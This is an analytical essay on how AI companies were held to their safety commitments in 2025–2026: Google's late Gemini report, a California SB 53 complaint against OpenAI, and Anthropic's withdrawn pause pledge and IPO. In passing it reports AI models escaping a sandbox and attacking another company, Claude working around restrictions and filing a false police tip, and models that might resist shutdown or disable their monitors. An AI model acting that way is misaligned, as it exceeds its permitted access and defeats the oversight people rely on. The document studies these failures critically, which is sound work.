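Gemini was very widely used throughout. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the full technical report that the Gemini Team released in the summer, put the Gemini app's audience at 400 million users. Another 1.5 billion people a month saw its AI summaries in Google's search results, many of them without having chosen to use Gemini. A single count can't rule out that some users left because of the model card, but it makes a mass departure unlikely. The late report also gave users little reason to leave. Someone who had waited for the results before using Gemini would have learned that it had reached no critical level, and could sensibly have started using it then.

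Google's later reporting is better in some respects. It published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its next notable release, and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro that describes how the model might help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. That is far more than the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card contained. But the existence of these documents doesn't show that they were published on time, and full reports remain rare. Google DeepMind's safety page, in a version from April 2026 or later, has a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro and directs readers to model cards for summaries. This fits the policy Google announced in 2025 of publishing one detailed report per model family.

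Prompt safety reporting matters more as releases speed up. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a record pace for Google's smaller models, roughly one a month. If Google took 34 days to report on each, some reports would appear after Google had already replaced the model.

Google revised its framework 24 days after receiving the letter, but this timing is weak evidence that the letter prompted the improvements. Google had issued earlier versions in May 2024 and February 2025, and issued another in April 2026. It revises the document every seven to nine months, so the September 2025 version was due anyway, and Google had probably drafted much of it before the letter arrived. That version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, promises a risk assessment "for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model, which is close to the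 definition the parliamentarians wanted. However, the new wording concerns when Google assesses a model, whereas the signatories had asked when it would publish the results.

New legal duties are another possible cause. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such reports, took effect in January 2026. The April 2026 framework is firmer than its predecessor because it places the assessment "prior to" the first external deployment, and it also cites Anthropic's plan for complying with SB 53. That citation shows that Google was following a rival's response to the law, but not that the law caused the change. From 2026 onwards, a punctual report from Google is weak evidence that criticism works, because the law would have required one anyway.

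### The five questions

Anyone could have looked for the model card, but only specialists knew there should be one. The lack of early government testing was harder to see. Google and the UK institute knew about it, and parliamentarians learned of it from a magazine five months later.

Journalists called the late report an "apparent violation". PauseAI and the letter's signatories were more definite that it was a breach, which Google denied. The judgement depended on what "deploying" means and how late a report can be, and the companies and governments had not specified either.

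**Who acted?** Campaigners and individual parliamentarians did, and they used voice rather than exit. Neither the British nor the American government took public action.

Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro brought the company some bad press and a few awkward questions, but no measurable loss of money or customers. Most users probably tolerated the delay because they didn't know about it. That can't explain the British government's tolerance, at least after August, when members of its own parliament complained.

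Google has since published fuller reports and moved its assessments to the first external release. But it did not publicly accept that it had done anything wrong, and its reply to the letter gave no due date for the next report.

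## The complaint against OpenAI under California's frontier AI law

Britain had no law under which it could act on Google's late report. In California, however, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has legally required developers to follow their own safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it.

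### What SB 53 requires

The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these larger companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

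By the day it deploys a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. A 34-day delay like Google's would now break the law. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets third parties use it, unless the main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. The Seoul commitments did not define deployment.

A company may rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still have violated the law.

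The duty to report incidents is narrow. Companies have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident count only if they injure or kill someone, or cause harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke that behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI therefore had no duty to report its models' attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

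The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The governor had already vetoed a stricter bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he had worked to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

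### The missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

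A High rating for cybersecurity calls for several kinds of protection. Some prevent outsiders from misusing the model, and OpenAI described these at length. Others guard against *misalignment*, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so they apply more to OpenAI's own use of the model than to its public release. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills, working inside the company's network, could disable the systems meant to monitor it.

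OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex but checked the model's actions only after they occurred. According to the system card, this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards it was now legally required to apply. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had published both the rule and a description of what it had done, so The Midas Project did not need a leak or a whistleblower. But the rule is in one row of a table in a 21-page framework, and the description is in a note near the end of a long technical report.

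### How ambiguous the wording is

OpenAI argues that the framework requires misalignment safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In a note in the system card, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promises to make this meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

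Four parts of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Part of the framework | What it says | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | "Require" misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | The critics', because it doesn't mention autonomy |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | Models that could bypass safeguards are a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
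| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | If the model is also High in any tracked category, require a misalignment safeguards report | Mostly the critics', because the cybersecurity rule would otherwise add little |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | A developer may show that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously | Either |

OpenAI's reading has some basis. One can argue that a model doesn't need a safeguard against a danger it can't cause, and the column of safeguards is headed "guidelines". The text also confused at least one outsider long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, concluded that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but described the details as confusing to work out. The post is scathing about OpenAI's honesty, so sympathy for the company is unlikely to explain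 that complaint.

The critics' reading is still the better one. The requirement itself has no exception for models without autonomy, and a rule's reason is not usually an extra condition for applying it. If a sign bans dogs from a field because they frighten the sheep, the ban still applies when the sheep are elsewhere. OpenAI's interpretation would also make the cybersecurity rule largely duplicate the separate entry on autonomy.

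OpenAI could have satisfied even the stricter of the two readings by showing that the model lacked autonomy, so the choice between them matters less than it first appears. The critics' reading put the burden of proof on OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, while under OpenAI's own reading it had no obligation unless the model could do so.

The evidence on that point was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model failed every challenge in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's view. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon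 autonomy". However, OpenAI defines the full ability strictly, requiring that the model be able to carry out something like a major cyberattack by itself, including tricking people where necessary.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently, which is a more serious criticism than the argument about wording. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had seen no evidence of it. With no reliable test for autonomy, the cautious approach would have been to assume that the model had that too.

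The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have avoided the legal dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 would have allowed this if OpenAI published and justified the change. Because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card, it would be hard to prove that it misled anyone. The allegation that OpenAI failed to follow its framework is stronger, and good faith is no defense to it.

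The case could also fail, however a court read the table, if the binding document were not the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, which need not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate and thinner document for the purpose. Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI did not argue in its reply to Nolan that a different document was binding.

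The July attack made the Midas Project's concern look more reasonable. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the models involved "clearly" had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a good question about those newer models, but the attack does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### The attorney general's silence

In February, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, the office was not known to have taken any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued OpenAI in November over the July attack, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

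This silence does not establish tolerance. The office may still be collecting evidence, may have let the matter drop, or may have examined the documents and decided that OpenAI was right. A subpoena, a settlement or a public statement closing the matter would distinguish these possibilities.

Ten months is not long to prepare the first case under a law, especially for an office that was still building its expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta had only recently announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The November lawsuit also makes it unlikely that his office is indulgent towards OpenAI, although it may have decided that this allegation was not worth pursuing. But if the office stays silent for years, whatever its reasons, other developers will reasonably conclude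 that breaking a framework carries little risk, and the law will deter them less.

No business is known to have stopped using Codex, OpenAI's coding product, over the allegation. Customers had less reason than the state to respond, because the disputed safeguards would have protected OpenAI's internal network and, indirectly, the public. A programmer who used GPT-5.3-Codex to fix a website got the same service with or without them.

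Changes in the use of Codex would be poor evidence of what customers thought of OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI released the model in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, while OpenAI held back the full API access that would let businesses automate it at scale. Usage would tend to rise as OpenAI lifted that restriction, even if some customers disapproved.

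OpenAI began changing its policies only after the July attack on another company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was tightening its research systems and preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, though it had once opposed the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes. The attack is a likelier cause of these changes than the complaint, which concerned a table and was six months old.

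### What a $1 million fine costs OpenAI

Take $20 billion a year as a round figure for OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the company earned about $38,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ $38,000 ≈ 26 minutes

The maximum fine for one violation was therefore equal to about 26 minutes of revenue, and the $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have equaled nearly four and a half hours. If OpenAI really earned $30 billion a year, the $1 million fine was equal to about 18 minutes. The fine is largest relative to revenue for the developers least able to pay it. For the smallest companies subject to the law's main duties, which earn just over $500 million a year, $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue.

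Delaying a release can easily cost more than the fine. OpenAI's revenue of $20 billion a year came to about $55 million a day. If adding the safeguards had delayed the release by a day and cost OpenAI 2% of that day's revenue, it would have lost $1.1 million. A purely profit-seeking company would then have preferred to pay the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

The total fine depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. If each day of internal use without the required safeguards were a separate violation, 100 days could cost up to $100 million, or nearly two days' revenue. A ruling against OpenAI could also do damage beyond the fine, because customers and investors who had accepted the company's explanation would learn that a court had found it wrong.

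### The EU's code and New York's RAISE Act

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the company's framework contained a fairly specific rule. If OpenAI had promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards", the group would have had much less to complain about. SB 53 lets the attorney general punish a company that ignores its framework or leaves out a required subject, but not one whose framework covers every required subject with weak commitments.

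New York's RAISE Act has the same limitation. O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), written before the act became law, found that both it and California's law target the largest developers and rely on them to write and disclose safety protocols. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess developers. It takes effect in January 2027, too late to apply to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

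The European Union's system goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. Developers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which commits them to write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

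| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek or impose a fine | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum as a share of OpenAI's year, at $20 billion | 26 minutes | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | 11 days |
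| Can the regulator object to a weak framework that the company follows? | No, if it covers the required subjects | No, if it covers the required subjects | Yes, if it leaves systemic risks too high |

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues on behalf of the Midas Project that all three systems let companies decide what goes in their frameworks and do the checking themselves. That is largely true of the two state laws but only half true of the EU, where companies still draft their own frameworks and choose their own risk thresholds but have an underlying duty to control the risk. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the Commission could ask OpenAI for its evidence on autonomy and decide whether the safeguards were adequate, without first settling what "in conjunction with" meant. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is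 too early to judge how willing it is to use them.

Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the lack of detailed rules in California's law may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but would not leave them to the companies either. In American financial reporting, an expert non-profit writes the accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and companies don't choose the rules they are audited against. A similar body for AI could have defined long-range autonomy, and a test for it, before OpenAI had to decide whether its own model had it.

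## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause, and the investors who bought its shares

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic openly withdrew its 2023 pledge to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. This differs from OpenAI's case, in which the company and its critics disagreed about what its framework required. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month, at $965 billion in May, and at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. Investors plainly tolerated the change, but it is much less clear that they approved of it.

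### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it couldn't put them in place.

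Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also accounts for better methods, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, training would stop. It could resume only after the company had shown that the warning was false or put the safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

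Anthropic kept the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. It expected most changes to be "incremental", but could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. But in a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

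Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the pledge

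Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
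| Rivals release dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| Money | Plan finances so that a pause is affordable | No equivalent promise |
| Goals for better safeguards | Conditions for training and release | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Publish test results where possible | Publish a full risk report every three to six months |
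| Checks on compliance | Quarterly report by a company officer to the board and the trust | Roughly yearly review by an outside party, and outside review of some risk reports |

The last two rows are improvements. The risk reports must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if these pose significant extra risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. That is probably the most likely situation, and it is also the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by keeping a pledge to pause.

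Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. That version still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

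In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described two further practical problems. First, the company had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the tests were inconclusive. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. Second, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

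Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave its fullest defense in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He reports that the old rules worked well when the target was within reach. For example, the level 3 safeguards required many teams to cooperate on stopping users from tricking the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts that Anthropic would have achieved this without the policy.

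Meeting the next level soon, by contrast, would have meant a pause that might last years, so declaring that a model had the dangerous abilities that required it could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked those abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he no longer wanted its risk assessments to have such damaging consequences.

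This argument is serious and unusually candid, but it also supports a different remedy. If a company can't comfortably judge its own models when the answer might stop its business, someone else could judge them. Version 3.0 goes a little way toward this by using outside reviewers, but they can only comment, and the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision.

Karnofsky's case against Anthropic pausing alone depends on how others would react. He expects that, without clear evidence of danger, most people would think the company was raising a false alarm, and companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity. A pause might instead persuade governments that the danger was real. Nobody has tried a long pause, so his prediction is untested.

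Futurism also pointed out that the change came while the Pentagon was threatening a $200 million contract over Anthropic's limits on military use. A connection is doubtful. Karnofsky writes that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the contract was worth only around 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026.

### Whether an open change can be a breach

On one view, Anthropic weakened its pledge but did not breach it. The company followed its own procedure for changing the policy and published the new version with its reasons, and no one has shown that it had passed a point at which the old version required a pause. The Seoul commitments also allow such changes.

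Commenters on Karnofsky's post argued against that view. One recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. The commenter argued that a company has promised nothing if it can rewrite a promise to pause whenever pausing looks unwise, and wrote, "That's not how commitments work." Another wrote that people had based career choices on the pledge and had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the trigger for pausing.

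Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also said Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The warning in the 2023 text is narrower. It describes a reckless actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and says Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. METR's introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, did suggest a broader escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, but a company using it would have to say plainly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic could have put a similar clause in its first policy, and critics would have known what they were relying on.

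Anthropic's pledge to pause mattered most for the moment when pausing would be expensive. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Formally, Anthropic diluted the pledge rather than breaching it, but for people who had relied on employees' assurances, the effect was much the same. Their position was like that of a homeowner whose insurer cancels flood cover in dry weather, with proper notice. The homeowner has no claim for a flood that hasn't happened, but has lost the protection that made the policy worth buying.

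Anthropic's openness about its 2026 decision still mattered, because critics could argue about it on the day Anthropic announced it. The company had been less open about an earlier change. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before it trained a level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) found that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but its main list of revisions didn't highlight it.

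One commenter also objected that Karnofsky stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic sold shares. That is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

Later in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached outside organisations' systems during evaluations. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

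In the best-known case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

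These incidents were safeguard failures, but they would not have triggered the old pledge, which concerned disasters that might kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The delay is more troubling than the tip itself, because a developer can't stop behavior it hasn't noticed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to monitor internal use of level 3 models for unexpected attempts to act in the real world, and to respond promptly. That promise may never have covered a model as small as Haiku 4.5, so the delay did not necessarily break a rule, but it does show how incomplete the company's monitoring still was.

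Outsiders could not have discovered most of this on their own, so Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it. A count of known incidents will make a company that reports its failures look worse than one that stays silent.

### What the prospectus told investors

By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, and it filed the public version on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The rocket company SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used about 38 pages for its risks.

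In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models might resist being shut down or gain access to other organisations' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the risks of AI acting on its own. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic also admitted its models may recognise when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

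The prospectus also presented safety failures as a financial risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that models could develop faster than adequate safety measures, leading to incidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation. A serious incident at another developer could hurt Anthropic too. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* adds that the company might have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense".

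Investors learned much less about what Anthropic would give up for safety. Wang and Soni report that, in the draft, Anthropic called the returns on safety spending uncertain and did not disclose the amount. The company had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. It told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, so they had little reason to expect a long voluntary pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the public filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

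The number of pages of warnings is poor evidence of candor, because companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. Shareholders can't easily complain later about a risk they were warned about. But the warnings left people who bought the shares little excuse for thinking Anthropic was an ordinary software company.

### How much of the valuation came from revenue

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, and its revenue nearly did too. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% on the second. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives a rough annual rate. For May, Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 opening path to a possible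 trillion-dollar IPO* reports the company's own figure.

| 2026 | Valuation | Annual rate of revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, private funding | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| May, private funding | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, at the offer price | About $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Investors paid between 20 and 22 times annual revenue each time. Revenue growth can therefore account for almost the whole rise, though the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy may still have had some effect. A company's multiple often falls as its growth slows, so something else may have kept Anthropic's from falling, and the policy change could have been a small part of it.

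The share price swung much more erratically once public trading began. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, and that they closed the first day up 17%, at about $97. Within a week they had fallen below $83, but by 4 December they were at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price.

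### Why buying the shares does not show approval

An investor could have welcomed the new policy, since a promise to pause is a promise to stop releasing the models that bring in revenue. But even a strong opinion about the pledge would be hard to see in the price. Suppose investors had believed that the old pledge had a 5% chance of forcing a pause that would destroy 30% of Anthropic's value. These numbers are invented. Withdrawing the pledge would then have raised the company's value by 1.5%:

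0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015

The shares rose more than ten times as much on their first day. Anthropic also had no public share price in February, when it changed the policy, or in early October, when it reported the incidents, so nobody can measure how the stock market reacted to either.

By November, this information was no longer new. Investors who expected safety failures to bring fines or lost customers could have offered less for the shares. A buyer who pays $83 for something that would be worth $90 without the risk has taken the risk to the investment seriously and bought anyway, without judging the risk to other people.

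Investors who wanted a safer frontier developer also had few alternatives. Anthropic's main rivals had retreated from their own pause pledges, and the Future of Life Institute still graded Anthropic highest, so selling its shares to buy a rival's would have made little sense as a protest.

Shareholders who disapproved but stayed would have had little influence. According to Mowshowitz, one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. The trust will elect most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written for investors before the filing, treated founder control and the future of the trust as major unknowns. So at least some investors were watching how Anthropic governed itself, even if they weren't studying its safety levels.

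Google and Amazon had a further reason to be patient, because they profit from Anthropic's growth as both investors and suppliers. They own non-voting shares in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend about $110 billion on computing with each of them. A long pause would also be awkward for Anthropic, because it owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computers. It could have afforded a short pause, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

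### The employees' doubts and the November delay

Investors received another warning on 24 November, five days after the shares began trading. Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold models back.

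This was better information than most investors get about a safety shortfall, because employees can see tests that outsiders can't. It was still secondhand, and readers can't tell from a report about "many" employees how many disagreed. The shares dipped below the offer price at around the same time, but newly listed shares often swing in price, so the dip can't be attributed to the report.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It was moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

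That rise suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but it hardly proves that they reward it. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have been excited by what its models could do. Six weeks is also a short delay for a company whose existing models were selling well, and investors might react differently to a year-long one.

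Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, though critics had been putting pressure on the company. Days before the share offering, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, when he published a long essay on the subject. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later, which helps to explain why critics wanted action as well as statements.

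Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too, so the delay went further than he expected. It also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. Under the 2023 policy, though, outsiders could have asked which test had failed and which safeguard had to be in place before training resumed. This time Anthropic will review its progress in January, and it alone will decide whether it has made enough.

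## The US government's actions against Anthropic and the ChatGPT boycott

Anthropic made its own decision to delay in November 2026, but earlier that year the US government had twice tried to overrule the company on safety, for opposite reasons. In February, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department forced it to take its two newest models offline because officials feared that users could get past the safeguards. Between these two actions, unusually many people deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

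### The Pentagon's demand

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human decision. The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026, for example, they allowed offensive cyber operations.

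Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in its terms, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

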